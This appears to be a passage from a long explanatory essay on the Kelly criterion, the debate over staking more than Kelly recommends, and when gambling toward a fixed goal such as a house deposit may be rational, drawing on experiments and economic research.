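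Stocks have a reasonably well-measured return and rarely lose everything. A long shot usually loses the whole stake, and its buyer is much less sure of the edge. A buyer can easily stake the same 1.57 times Kelly on a long shot by accident. With the 2 percent ticket, believing that the chance of winning is 2.6 percent is enough.

### Betting on a coin that favours heads

People can choose bad stakes even when they know the edge exactly. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2016), Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people $25 each and 30 minutes to bet on a simulated coin. They told the players in bold type that the coin had a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their money on either side at even odds, and had time for about 300 flips. Each player kept whatever was left at the end, up to $250. Players knew there would be a maximum but learned the amount only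 if they placed a bet that could reach it.

Most participants were economics and finance students or young professionals at financial firms. The Kelly stake was 20 percent of the player's money on heads on every flip. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, players who steadily bet between 10 and 20 percent had about a 95 percent chance of reaching the maximum.

Only 21 percent of the players reached the maximum payout, even though Haghani and Dewey counted anyone who finished with at least $200. Another 28 percent went bust, finishing with less than $2. A third of all players, including those who went bust, ended with less than the $25 they started with. The average payout was $91, compared with just under $240 for a steady bettor.

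The average bet was 15 percent of the player's money, which would have been a very good constant stake, but bets varied widely. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip, some of them on tails. Some raised their bets after losing, while others bet the same small amount each time. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once, and 29 players did so more than five times. Players who often bet on tails were more likely to do so after a string of heads, as if tails were due.

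Even if $25 was a trivial sum to the players, they had reason to be careful with it, because the account was worth far more than $25 to someone who planned to keep playing. A player who bet everything on heads on the first flip had a 40 percent chance of losing an opportunity worth almost $240. Even a player who cared only about the average payout should have avoided that bet.

Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and it didn't seem to help two of them. One barely doubled the $25, and the other broke even after about 100 flips. In interviews afterwards, Haghani and Dewey found that betting a constant share of their money was surprisingly unintuitive to players.

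The coin was a much easier test than a long shot because the players knew the true chance of winning, won more often than they lost, and saw each result within seconds. A player who bet 40 percent of their money each time, twice the Kelly stake, still had about a 70 percent chance of reaching the maximum. Someone who repeatedly stakes five times the Kelly amount on the 2 percent ticket has an 87 percent chance of winning at least once in 100 draws, but will typically have lost more than three-quarters of their money after those draws.

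## Whether a rational investor has to follow the Kelly criterion

Someone who keeps staking more than the Kelly amount will probably end up poorer than someone who follows the rule. Economists and gamblers have argued for decades about whether this makes the larger stakes irrational. Critics of high-variance bets often say it does, but a person can reasonably care about more than the probable result.

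### What Breiman proved

Breiman proved in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) that the Kelly gambler's lead over anyone using an essentially different strategy almost surely grows without limit. He also proved that no strategy takes less time, on average, to reach a very large sum.

In *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1975), the mathematician Edward Thorp counts a strategy as essentially different from the Kelly rule only if its shortfall in expected log wealth grows without limit. Suppose a stock is equally likely to turn each dollar into $4 or 25 cents. The Kelly rule puts half of wealth into it each round. Someone who puts everything into the stock once and follows Kelly from then on has a 50 percent chance of ending the first round with 1.6 times the Kelly investor's wealth and keeping that proportional lead forever.

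Breiman's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the expected shortfall stops growing after one round. It also doesn't cover someone who buys one oversized lottery ticket, or any fixed number of them. Breiman wrote that the right stake "depends, of course, on what our goal utility is".

### Samuelson's three investors

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), Samuelson argued that a strategy can be almost sure to finish ahead without having the highest expected utility. He granted in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big though years* (1979) that a Kelly investor would almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

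He illustrated the point in letters to William Ziemba, a defender of the Kelly criterion. Ziemba published the example in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing* (2016). Three investors can divide their money between cash and the stock that pays $4 or 25 cents. Dick has logarithmic utility. Tom's utility is the square root of wealth, which flattens more slowly than the logarithm, and Harriet's is −1 divided by wealth, which flattens faster.

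| Investor | Share in the stock | Mean gain per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 100% | 112.5% | 0% |
| Dick (Kelly) | 50% | 56% | 25% |
| Harriet | 22% | 25% | 18% |

These shares don't change with the number of rounds, because for utility functions of this form the best share doesn't depend on the investor's wealth or the time remaining.

Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to put half her money in the stock. Each dollar then becomes $2.50 or 62.5 cents, and her expected utility is

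½ × (−1/2.5) + ½ × (−1/0.625) = −1,

which is exactly the utility of keeping the dollar in cash. To Harriet, the Kelly stake is worth no more than not investing at all, while her own stake is worth as much as a certain gain of 11 percent. Repeating the bet makes the difference larger.

| Rounds | Chance that Kelly finishes ahead of Harriet's own strategy | Worth of Kelly to Harriet, per $1 | Worth of her own strategy, per $1 |
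|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1 | $1.11 |
| 10 | 62% | $1 | $2.87 |
| 100 | 96% | $1 | about $37,600 |

After 100 rounds Harriet would almost certainly be richer with Kelly, but it would still be a terrible choice by her own standards, because her valuation depends on extremely unlucky runs. Runs with at least 80 losses in 100 rounds happen about once in 1.8 billion tries, yet they account for more than half of the average that makes Kelly look so bad to her.

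The mathematics is correct, but few real investors are like Harriet. She cares enormously about the difference between losing 99.9 percent of her money and losing 99.9999 percent, whereas someone with a salary or a pension would hardly notice it. Samuelson also considered people whose utility has both an upper and a lower limit. For them, Kelly can be the best of the strategies that always stake the same share of wealth. They can do better by varying the share, usually taking more risk than Kelly when poor and less when rich. Over a long series of bets, many fixed shares close to Kelly's do about as well as Kelly.

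Offered the ticket with a 2 percent chance of paying 100 times its price, Harriet would stake 0.4 percent of her wealth, Dick 1 percent and Tom 3 percent. Typical wealth shrinks at stakes above about 2.5 percent. Tom accepts that because he puts more value than Dick does on the rare outcomes in which he wins several times.

### What the defenders of Kelly concede

Thorp agreed with Samuelson that maximising growth doesn't maximise every investor's expected utility. He had already shown, for example, that someone who wants the highest average wealth should bet everything on every favourable toss. Thorp recommended the Kelly criterion to people with particular goals, such as almost surely growing their wealth faster than other strategies would, or quickly reaching a sum far above what they have now. He thought these goals suited most institutional fund managers, and rich families who spend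 little of their wealth. When Markowitz suggested that long-run investors with other utility functions behaved absurdly, Thorp called the suggestion "unsubstantiated and unreasonable".

Thorp did resist one of Samuelson's arguments. Samuelson had pointed out that preferring whichever strategy is more likely to finish ahead can produce circular preferences. Thorp illustrated the problem with three dice. The first has a 3 on every face, the second has four 4s and two 1s, and the third has two 5s and four 2s. The second usually beats the first, the third usually beats the second, and the first usually beats the third. But the circle can't arise if the favored strategy in each comparison is almost certain to win. If A beats B 99 percent of the time and B beats C 99 percent of the time, A must beat C at least 98 percent of the time.

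That answers the objection for very long series, but long shots can take thousands of bets to get near such odds. Even with much better bets, a Kelly bettor can lose money over hundreds of bets. Ziemba reports a simulation of 1,000 gamblers who each start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, each with a 14 percent edge and at least a 19 percent chance of winning. With Kelly stakes, the median gambler finished with about $17,000, and 166 made more than 100 times their money. Another 130 failed to make a profit, and the lowest final total was $18.

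Ziemba accepts all of Samuelson's theoretical points and treats them as cautions for people who use the rule. He also quotes Markowitz, who tried to reconcile the two sides. In Markowitz's view, Kelly is the wrong strategy however long the game if an investor values final wealth according to a function like Tom's or Harriet's, but it becomes the best strategy as the game gets longer if the investor values the rate of growth achieved. Samuelson had already called this kind of criterion arbitrary, and an investor needs some reason to care more about the growth rate than about final wealth.

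Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, try to settle the dispute by extending Kelly's analysis to a limited number of bets and asking which strategy is most likely to achieve a given rate of return. They find a family of strategies that match those of investors with different degrees of risk aversion. This puts preferences like Harriet's in Kelly's terms, but the gambler still has to decide how much growth to give up for a better chance of success.

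### Repeated bets and the median

A similar dispute took place on LessWrong in 2021. SimonM's *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* argued that the criterion is really about repeated bets. Staking everything each round on the earlier bet, which gains 50 percent or loses 40 percent, makes most players poorer. Someone who stakes only 10 percent of their money each round gains 5 percent or loses 4 percent, and typically makes money. Comparing these typical outcomes doesn't require a utility function.

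The reply, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, points out that repetition alone doesn't favour the smaller stake. When bets are independent, the average growth factor for the whole series is the product of the average growth factors for each round. A person who wants the highest average wealth should therefore maximise the average in every round, however many there are. Most people dislike the bets this requires, which implies that they care about something other than average wealth.

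One argument for following the Kelly criterion is that, over a long enough series of bets, the Kelly stake gives the highest median wealth and the highest wealth at any other fixed percentile. The objection is that judging by the median ignores how bad the worst 49 percent of outcomes are, which is a poor way to manage risk.

Another difficulty is that "long enough" can be very long for long shots. The median buyer of the 2 percent ticket wins nothing in 34 draws and once in 35. The stake with the best median result is therefore zero for 34 draws but 1.9 percent, nearly twice the Kelly amount, for 35. That stake converges to the Kelly amount only over many more draws.

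SimonM also listed competitive optimality, the property that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time. The reply accepted this as an argument that doesn't depend on logarithmic utility. But this simple version is false for long shots. After one draw of the 2 percent ticket, a person who bought nothing is ahead of the Kelly bettor 98 percent of the time. In the theorem behind the claim, by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover, the Kelly player may first exchange the starting money for a fair random amount, which removes the advantage of being slightly ahead.

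The two sides ended up close to agreement. SimonM said that people rarely know their own utility function and need a rule they can repeat without risking ruin. The reply concluded that Kelly is a decent rule of thumb, mainly because there is separate evidence that most people value money roughly logarithmically. This gives most people, though not Tom, a good reason to stay near the Kelly stake.

### Averages over time

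In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters tries to do without utility altogether, starting from a distinction in physics. A quantity is ergodic if its average across many cases at one moment equals its average in a single case over a long time. Wealth in the 50-or-minus-40 game is not ergodic, since the mean across players grows while a single player's wealth eventually shrinks.

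Peters argues that an expected value is an average across parallel lives, of which a person lives only one. He concludes that people should maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. If gains and losses are proportional to wealth, that means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly did. If they don't depend on wealth, it means maximising expected wealth. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters argued that Bernoulli had found the growth rate by accident and mistaken it for a fact about psychology. On this view, anyone whose bets compound should follow Kelly, whatever their taste for risk.

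Economists have mostly objected to the premise. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory is about choosing between uncertain outcomes, and that a person may face such a choice only once. Weighing outcomes that might never happen is an ordinary part of making a decision, and it doesn't require believing in parallel lives or assuming anything about averages over time.

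They also give a case in which the growth rate is a bad guide. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a small fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 99.99 percent, and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros. B gives a better than 99.9 percent chance of ending with $10 million. But its growth rate is lower than A's, because the logarithm of such a tiny remainder is a huge negative number.

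Anyone sensible would choose B. Peters could answer that growth rates describe long series and that three rounds are too few, but most decisions about long shots also involve too few rounds. The example is equally a problem for Bernoulli, since an investor with exactly logarithmic utility would also choose A. The logarithm measures the value of ordinary gains and losses reasonably well, but it is a very poor measure of the difference between having almost nothing and having even less.

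Another objection, raised by critics on LessWrong, is that Peters assumes the conclusion by choosing to average growth as a ratio instead of a difference, since averaging ratios over time is much the same as taking logarithms.

Some experimental evidence supports Peters. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder, Rabe, Morville and colleagues had the same people choose between gambles in two settings. In one, each result added or subtracted a sum of money, and in the other it multiplied the player's wealth. People behaved as if their utility was roughly linear in the first setting and roughly logarithmic in the second, as Peters predicts.

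Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of the study, doubted that it supports Peters's theory over others. Participants made 312 choices in each setting, but their payment depended on only ten of them, drawn at random, and was capped at about $560. The analysis treated every choice as if it stood alone. Compounding is also harder to work out than addition, and people are more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. Even if the result holds up, it shows that people become more careful when gains compound, not that they ought to follow the Kelly criterion.

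### Donors who are small relative to a cause

Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, but a small donor to a large cause may have little reason to. Suppose someone has $10,000 to give to a cause with total funding of $100 million, and the good it does rises with the logarithm of its funding. Spending the whole $10,000 on the 2 percent ticket would raise the average gift to $20,000. Because the cause is so large, the gamble would be worth almost that much to it, the same as a certain gift of $19,900.

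Under the Kelly rule, the donor should stake only $101 of the $10,000 if that is all the money considered. The same rule would allow a stake of about $1 million if it were applied to the cause's whole $100 million. A donor can therefore stake far more than the Kelly amount for their own fund while exposing the cause as a whole to hardly any risk.

The argument fails for a donor who provides much of the funding. Suppose the donor provides half of it and considers staking that entire half on a double-or-nothing bet. Under the same logarithmic assumption, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 63 percent.

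### Double or nothing at 51 percent

A person whose utility is exactly linear in wealth should stake everything on a double-or-nothing bet with a 51 percent chance of winning, every time it is offered.

| Rounds | Mean wealth, starting from 1 | Chance of having anything left | Wealth if the player wins every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 0.00014% | about 1 million |

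The Kelly stake on the same coin is 2 percent of wealth, which raises mean wealth by only 0.4 percent over ten rounds. The all-in player's higher mean comes entirely from the 1 in 840 chance of winning all ten. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, betting everything does maximize the mean. If the player can choose when to stop, no stopping point is best, because one more all-in round always raises the mean, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

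Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, defended such bets in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would play and keep playing, provided that the new Earths were certain to be real and didn't interact with ours, and that the number of rounds was limited. After ten rounds, the chance that any Earth survived would be 1 in 840. Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, wrote half-jokingly in favour of "double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage".

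A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum rejected the Earth bet but defended a limited form of risk neutrality. The contributor imagined a town where all 1,024 people have a fatal parasite. Each gold coin cures one of them, chosen at random, and a donor has one coin. If the donor repeatedly stakes all the money on a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling it, stopping only when there is enough to cure everyone or nothing left, each resident's chance of survival rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 840.

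Another commenter replied that going all in is a bad strategy even there, if the donor can choose the stake and play as often as they like. Once the donor has more than one coin, smaller bets let them survive a loss. A strategy close to Kelly, with a minimum bet of one coin, would cure the whole town about 1 time in 26. If the donor could bet hundredths of a coin, the same strategy would succeed more than 94 percent of the time. Going all in makes sense only when the donor gets few offers or can't make smaller bets.

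The contributor accepted that the argument doesn't extend to the largest donors, because returns diminish. The second $100 million spent on AI safety research, for example, buys much less than the first. A small donor could still stake a whole gift on a 51 percent chance of winning, provided the bet remained favourable after tax. A tax of just 4 percent on the winnings would make it unfavourable.

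Donors also have to consider what other donors are doing. Suppose 1,024 people each stake $10,000 on ten consecutive rounds of double or nothing, with separate coin flips for each person. On average one of them wins about $10 million, although there is a 37 percent chance that nobody does. If they all bet on the same flips, the chance that the cause gets nothing rises to 99.9 percent. A tip that spreads through a community of donors can create the same problem by leading many of them to make the same bet.

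Bankman-Fried's Earth bet also risks other people's lives without their agreement, which the contributor thought close to a definition of evil. The contributor guessed that FTX would have had about an 80 percent chance of surviving with a different attitude to risk. FTX's customers had not agreed to stake their deposits, and in 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding them. Linear utility can justify a donor in gambling with a gift, but not with money that belongs to people who need it back.

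### Objections that don't depend on the logarithm

An investor who rejects the Kelly criterion can still have good reasons to refuse a lottery-like bet. A negative edge is reason enough for anyone who is risk-averse, because the bet lowers average wealth and adds risk. This holds for every utility function that flattens as wealth grows. Tom, Dick and Harriet would all refuse the half-percent ticket at any price above 50 cents, and so would the small donor, whose utility is almost linear. The exception is a bet that pays when the buyer's other investments do badly, as put options can, because it may reduce the buyer's total risk.

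Overestimating the odds also harms every bettor, especially those who care least about risk, because they bet more. Suppose the ticket believed to have a 2 percent chance of winning really has a 0.5 percent chance. On average, Harriet then loses 0.2 percent of her wealth per draw, Tom loses 1.5 percent, and the donor who staked everything loses half the gift. An argument for betting more than Kelly recommends therefore needs better evidence of an edge than an argument for following Kelly.

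When the edge is real, the objection that a stake is above the Kelly amount applies only to investors whose goals are roughly Dick's. After 100 draws at Tom's stake of 3 percent, mean wealth is 19 times the starting sum, but median wealth is 20 percent below it. Staking that much would be foolish for Dick but not for Tom.

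## Gambling to reach a target that saving cannot reach

Risk-averse people gain less utility from each extra dollar than from the one before, so they should normally refuse a bet that loses money on average. The strongest defence of such bets is that not everyone's utility follows this pattern. An extra $10,000 may do little for someone unless it is the last $10,000 they need for something important.

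### Curves that bend upward

In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets, both of which cost more than they pay back on average. Risk aversion explains the insurance but not the ticket. Friedman and Savage proposed that the curve relating utility to wealth flattens, then steepens over a middle range, then flattens again. In the middle range each extra dollar is worth more to a person than the last, so a win can help more than an equal loss hurts.

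Friedman and Savage wrote, "Men will and do take great risks to distinguish themselves." *Gambling for Goals* (Arkolakis, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) quotes their example of an unskilled worker who accepts a fair bet that will probably leave him among the poorest unskilled workers but has a small chance of lifting him into the middle class.

Markowitz objected in 1952 that this curve predicts that someone in the middle of the range would happily bet a large part of their wealth on a coin toss, which people rarely do. He proposed measuring utility from a person's customary wealth instead of from zero, so that the curve moves when their circumstances change and both rich and poor people can want a lottery ticket. According to a University of Oxford seminar abstract, he also put upper and lower limits on utility, so that an enormous prize does not justify buying a ticket however high the price.

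Neither curve explains why an extra dollar would be worth more than the one before. In *Why do People Buy Lottery Tickets?*, Ng (1965, often cited as Kwang) gave a reason, which is that people can't make some large purchases in part. Half a university degree is worth less than half as much as a whole one, and someone with half the deposit for a house can't buy half of it.

### A deposit on a house

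Arkolakis and colleagues give an example that makes the effect easy to calculate. A person with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility can buy a home with a $200,000 deposit, and owning it adds 1 to their utility. Without gambling, they should buy only if they have more than about $316,000. Below that, the deposit would leave too little for everything else.

Someone with $250,000 would therefore keep renting. Now suppose that they can take a fair bet with a 25 percent chance of raising their wealth to $400,000 and a 75 percent chance of cutting it to $200,000. If they win, they buy the home and have $200,000 left, so their expected utility is

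0.25 × (ln 200,000 + 1) + 0.75 × ln 200,000 = ln 200,000 + 0.25,

which is the utility of about $257,000. Taking the bet is worth nearly $7,000 more than refusing it.

Everyone with between $200,000 and $400,000 would like a fair bet with those two outcomes, and the poorer they are, the smaller the chance of winning. People outside that range are better off not gambling. The economist Larry Jones reached the same conclusion about the very poor and the very rich in *Indivisibilities and lotteries*, and later found that Ng had published the basic idea decades earlier.

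The person with $250,000 would also accept some unfavourable bets, but should refuse any with an edge worse than about −23 percent, however well the prize fits the deposit. At $300,000 the limit is about −46 percent, because a smaller prize is enough. Neither person should buy the half-percent ticket, which loses half the stake on average. The average contract under 10 cents on Polymarket lost about 6 percent, which might be acceptable, but the 60 percent loss on Kalshi's cheapest contracts would not be. A more valuable goal would justify bets with a worse edge.

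### Betting boldly

Suppose someone has $500, needs $1,000 by tomorrow and can raise the rest only by playing roulette. A bet on black wins on 18 of the 38 pockets of an American wheel, as *In three months, I’ll be in Vegas* (R-bloggers, 2013) explains, so a single $500 bet at even money has a 47.4 percent chance of reaching the target.

Betting a small constant amount until the money doubles or runs out is called timid play, and LibreTexts' *Timid Play* analyses it as a random walk between ruin and the target. If the player starts with enough for *n* bets and wants to double the money, the chance of success is

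1/(1 + (20/18)ⁿ).

| Size of each bet | Chance of turning $500 into $1,000 |
|---|---|
| $500 | 47.4% |
| $100 | 37.1% |
| $50 | 25.9% |
| $10 | 0.5% |
| $1 | about 1 in 76 billion trillion |

The casino keeps an average of 5.3 cents of every dollar staked, so a single $500 bet costs the player $26 on average. Someone who bets $1 at a time will stake about $9,500 in total before finishing, and the casino's share of that is the whole $500.

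Savage and the mathematician Lester Dubins later proved that the best strategy for someone who can make only one kind of unfavourable bet is bold play, which means staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Chen et al. report in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* that this remains true for even-money bets when inflation keeps raising the target.

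On a real wheel, betting on a single number does slightly better. It pays 35 to 1, so a first stake of $14.29 is enough to win the missing $500. If that bet loses, the player stakes a little more on the next spin, again just enough to reach $1,000. The player can make 24 attempts before the money nearly runs out, and the overall chance of success is about 48.1 percent. The casino takes less because the player stakes only about $360 on average.

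*Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable* shows that the advice reverses when the bets are favourable, and the player should make the smallest bet allowed. With a coin that wins 51 percent of the time, a single $500 bet doubles the money 51 percent of the time, while repeated $1 bets fail to do so only about once in 490 million tries. The case for one big gamble therefore depends on having no favourable bet, or no time to repeat it.

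### The last efficient portfolio

The investment adviser Franklin Parker makes a similar case for ordinary savers in CFA Institute's *Yes, You Should Gamble (Sometimes)* (2026). He defines risk as the chance of missing a goal, whereas standard portfolio theory defines it as volatility.

An efficient portfolio has the highest mean return available at its level of volatility. If people could borrow and sell short without limit, they could reach any mean return by accepting more volatility. Real investors can't, so the efficient portfolios end at what Parker calls the last efficient portfolio. Anyone who needs a return above that portfolio's mean can improve their chances of getting it by taking on more volatility, even if the mean return falls.

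Suppose the last efficient portfolio has a mean return of 8 percent a year and a volatility of 18 percent, while a gamble has a mean of 3 percent and a volatility of 60 percent. If returns follow a normal distribution, the chance of success depends on

(required return − mean return) ÷ volatility,

and a lower figure is better. For someone who needs 15 percent, the gamble increases the gap between the required return and the mean from 7 points to 12, but it more than triples the volatility.

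| Result after one year | Portfolio | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains at least 15% | 35% | 42% |
| Gains at least 6% | 54% | 48% |
| Loses more than 20% | 6% | 35% |
| Loses more than half | under 0.1% | 19% |

The gamble is the better choice only for people who need more than about 10.1 percent. For the person who needs 15 percent, it would be better even if its mean return were −8 percent. Parker concludes that the same gamble can be rational for one investor, or one goal, and irrational for another. He calls a gamble irrational when the extra volatility no longer makes up for the lower mean and the chance of success starts to fall.

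He has been cautious about acting on this. In *Prudent Investing with High‐Variance Assets*, a chapter of his book on goals-based investing, he admitted that he had not yet given a client such a portfolio, and he urged other advisers to read the chapter with suspicion.

### How long a shot the target needs

Assuming that returns are normally distributed hides the fact that bets with the same mean and volatility can have very different chances of reaching a target. A bet with a 2 percent chance of gaining 423 percent and a 98 percent chance of losing 5.6 percent has the same mean and volatility as the Parker-style gamble in the table, but it gives someone who needs a 15 percent gain only a 2 percent chance of success. Another bet with roughly the same mean and volatility has a 75 percent chance of gaining 38 percent and a 25 percent chance of losing everything. More variance helps only if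 it raises the probability of reaching the target.

Without a favourable bet, the chance of reaching a target can't exceed current wealth divided by the target. For the same reason, a fairly priced put has at most a 1 in 8 chance of rising eightfold. Turning $100,000 into $115,000 can therefore succeed up to 87 percent of the time. Prediction-market contracts fairly priced at 87 cents would come close to that. Their returns are negatively skewed, the opposite of a lottery ticket's. A long shot suits someone with $1,000 who needs $100,000, but even a fair one would succeed only 1 percent of the time.

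*Aspirational utility and investment behavior* (Aristidou, Giga and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern from a utility curve that jumps at a goal, such as owning a home or joining a higher social class. People just short of the goal should prefer a high chance of a small gain, and people further away should prefer a small chance of a large one. When the goal is more valuable, people should prefer less positive skewness, because they give up more of what they have for a better chance of success.

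Researchers tested the theory on university students, who chose between lotteries with equal means and variances but different skewness. If a student's winnings passed a threshold, the researchers also donated to a charity of the student's choice. Demand for negative skewness rose when the threshold was close, and demand for positive skewness rose when it was distant but reachable. The students differed a good deal, perhaps because some cared more about the donation than others. The experiment shows that a target can change which gamble people choose, though reaching a donation threshold is very different from funding a pension or buying a house.

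### The client's penny stocks

Parker illustrates his argument with a client who owned a handful of penny stocks worth fractions of a cent. The client had put about $100 into each and called them his lottery tickets. Parker suggested removing them from the account, but the client refused. About four years later, one of them reached $1.80. The client held more than 400,000 shares of it in a tax-free retirement account, and those shares were worth over $700,000.

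The story doesn't establish Parker's conclusion that the client was right. Readers hear about this client only because one of his stocks rose about 7,000-fold. Suppose 10,000 investors each held five stocks, and each stock had a 1 in 72,000 chance of rising 7,200-fold and otherwise became worthless. On average, the investors would lose 90 percent of what they paid, but there would still be an even chance that at least one of them had a story like this one.

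Parker also doesn't say that the client had a goal his other savings couldn't reach. Without one, the goals-based argument doesn't apply, and whether the purchase was rational depends on its edge or on what the client enjoyed about owning it. The client could easily afford to lose $100, so the purchase was harmless, but that doesn't make it a good way to fund a retirement.

### When a home moves out of reach

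If people gamble because their goals are blocked, they should take more risks as those goals become harder to reach. Housing provides the most direct evidence. *The housing crisis is also a crisis of hopelessness* (Ma, 2025) reports that median US house prices rose from 3.57 times median household income in 1984 to 5.81 times in 2022.

Ma describes research by the economists Seung Hyeong Lee and Younggeun Yoo, who argue that many young Americans are giving up on owning a home. They suggest that some people who can't save enough may turn to cryptocurrencies "as a last resort", and that such gambling "may appear rational".

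Lee and Yoo built a model of saving, work and investment over a lifetime and matched it to US data. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Some second-order effects of unaffordable housing* (2025), they project that people born in the 1990s will reach retirement with a homeownership rate 9.6 percentage points below their parents'. As people in the model lose hope of owning a home, they spend more of their wealth, work less and invest in riskier assets. Renters with little wealth behave the same way in the data.

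That comparison can't show that losing hope caused the behaviour, because someone who dislikes saving and enjoys risk may remain a renter for those reasons. The results also raise a problem for gambling as a plan. In the model, renters who are unlikely ever to own a home have almost no wealth for much of their lives, so their spending and investments rarely get them closer to one.

Arkolakis and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause. South Korea holds lotteries for the right to buy new apartments, typically at about 20 percent below market value. The researchers identified 1,347 probable winners from credit records and compared them with people who would win later. Ten months after winners could sign a contract, their use of cryptocurrency apps had fallen by 21 percent. The share who used the apps heavily had fallen by 4 percentage points, or about a third. Use of stock-trading apps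 didn't decline.

Chance largely decides who wins, so a difference in character is unlikely to explain the result. Winners also take on a mortgage and tie up money in a home, which could leave them less money for speculation, though winners outside the Seoul area did the same and didn't cut back on cryptocurrency. The study measured how often people opened an app, not how much money they had at stake.

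Becoming unemployed had the opposite effect. Among 474,227 Koreans with steady jobs, those who then became unemployed were 1.7 percentage points more likely to start using a cryptocurrency app than similar people who kept their jobs, an increase of about 6 percent. The effect is small, and having more free time could explain some of it, although unemployed people's use of most other kinds of app hardly changed.

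Arkolakis and colleagues asked 2,301 people whether they would prefer a certain 5 percent gain in wealth or a risky bet with the same average gain. Those who said they needed high-risk investments to reach their main goal were 21 percentage points more likely to choose the bet, after allowing for income, assets and other differences. Among renters who badly wanted a home, those with middling wealth, roughly $36,000 to $71,000, were the most likely to own cryptocurrency. The poorest respondents were the most likely to see a state lottery as their most realistic route. This fits the theory well, since people further from a goal need a bet with a larger payoff, even at lower odds.

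### Dutch lottery bonds

The finance researcher Gertjan Verdickt and his co-author Amaury De Vicq found similar behavior among small investors in the Netherlands. In 1905 the government banned traditional lotteries but still allowed lottery bonds, which repaid the buyer's money with interest and also entered the buyer in prize draws. Poorer people then put more money into these bonds, while wealthy people sold theirs.

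Verdickt's explanation is that a 7 percent return pleases a rich investor, but only a very large win can change a poor investor's place in society. He sees the same motive in people who buy obscure cryptocurrencies today.

The evidence comes from inheritance-tax records for 3,618 people, according to the University of Auckland's *Lotto reform* (2026). The records don't show who had bought lottery tickets before the ban, so De Vicq and Verdickt had to infer that the bonds replaced lottery tickets. Poorer people who lived near Belgium or Germany, where lotteries were still legal, were less likely to buy the bonds than poorer people who lived further away, which supports the inference.

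Buying a lottery bond also differs greatly from buying a memecoin, because a bondholder who never wins still gets the money back with interest. The Dutch evidence shows that small investors wanted a chance at a large prize, but it doesn't show that they were willing to risk losing their savings for it, or that doing so would have been wise.

Strong demand for lottery-like investments can also lower their returns. Bonaparte, Korniotis and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Inflation Gamble* that people seek such investments when inflation makes them feel poorer. Between 1963 and 2022, US stocks with large recent one-day jumps trailed the calmest stocks by 0.15 percentage points a month among stocks whose prices were least sensitive to inflation, and by 0.70 points among the most sensitive. If feeling poorer causes the extra demand, the people with the strongest reason to gamble give up the most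 return by doing so.

### Failing by a little or by a lot

A person who cares only about the chance of reaching the target treats missing it by $1 as no better than losing everything. In the earlier example, that person would put all $100,000 into contracts at 87 cents and accept a 13 percent chance of losing it all.

Samuelson thought it was a basic mistake to look only at the probability of a gain. He illustrated this with the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, so whatever each game costs, someone who can play long enough and cover any losses on the way will almost certainly come out ahead by any sum they like. A person who looked only at that probability would therefore agree to any price.

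Defenders of goals-based gambling can reply that a small shortfall is sometimes about as bad as a large one. A patient who needs $50,000 for an operation by Friday gains little from having $49,000. They can also reply that other investors can set aside enough for essential needs and gamble only with the rest. Both replies are reasonable, but they require the investor to say how bad each shortfall would be. The deposit example already does this by assigning a utility to the wealth left after a loss, and under those utilities the best gamble risks a fall to $200,000 but no lower.

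People can also adjust many of their targets. Arkolakis and colleagues prove that the reason to gamble disappears in their model if people can scale a goal down and each extra dollar spent on it adds no more benefit than the one before. Someone who can buy a smaller flat, or one further from the city, has less reason to gamble for a larger one. In the survey, however, people also said they needed risky investments for goals that are easy to adjust, such as retirement. Arkolakis and colleagues suggest that people may think in categories such as success and failure, which would make a flexible goal feel fixed. This helps explain why people gamble, but before recommending a risky investment, an adviser could reasonably question whether falling short of the original goal would be a failure.

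### Saving, borrowing and waiting

The person who has $100,000 and needs $115,000 has options besides gambling. Each extra $1,000 they save during the year lowers the required return by a percentage point. If they can save $7,000, they need a return of only 8 percent. The ordinary portfolio will deliver that half the time, which is better than the gamble's 42 percent chance of success. Waiting a second year, without saving more, also raises the portfolio's chance to about 50 percent.

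Borrowing can also help an investor reach the target. If the investor can borrow at 4 percent and hold twice as much of the portfolio, the mean return rises to 12 percent and the volatility to 36 percent, which gives a 47 percent chance of gaining 15 percent. Parker assumes the investor can't borrow, which is realistic for many people, but those with access to affordable credit have reason to compare borrowing with gambling.

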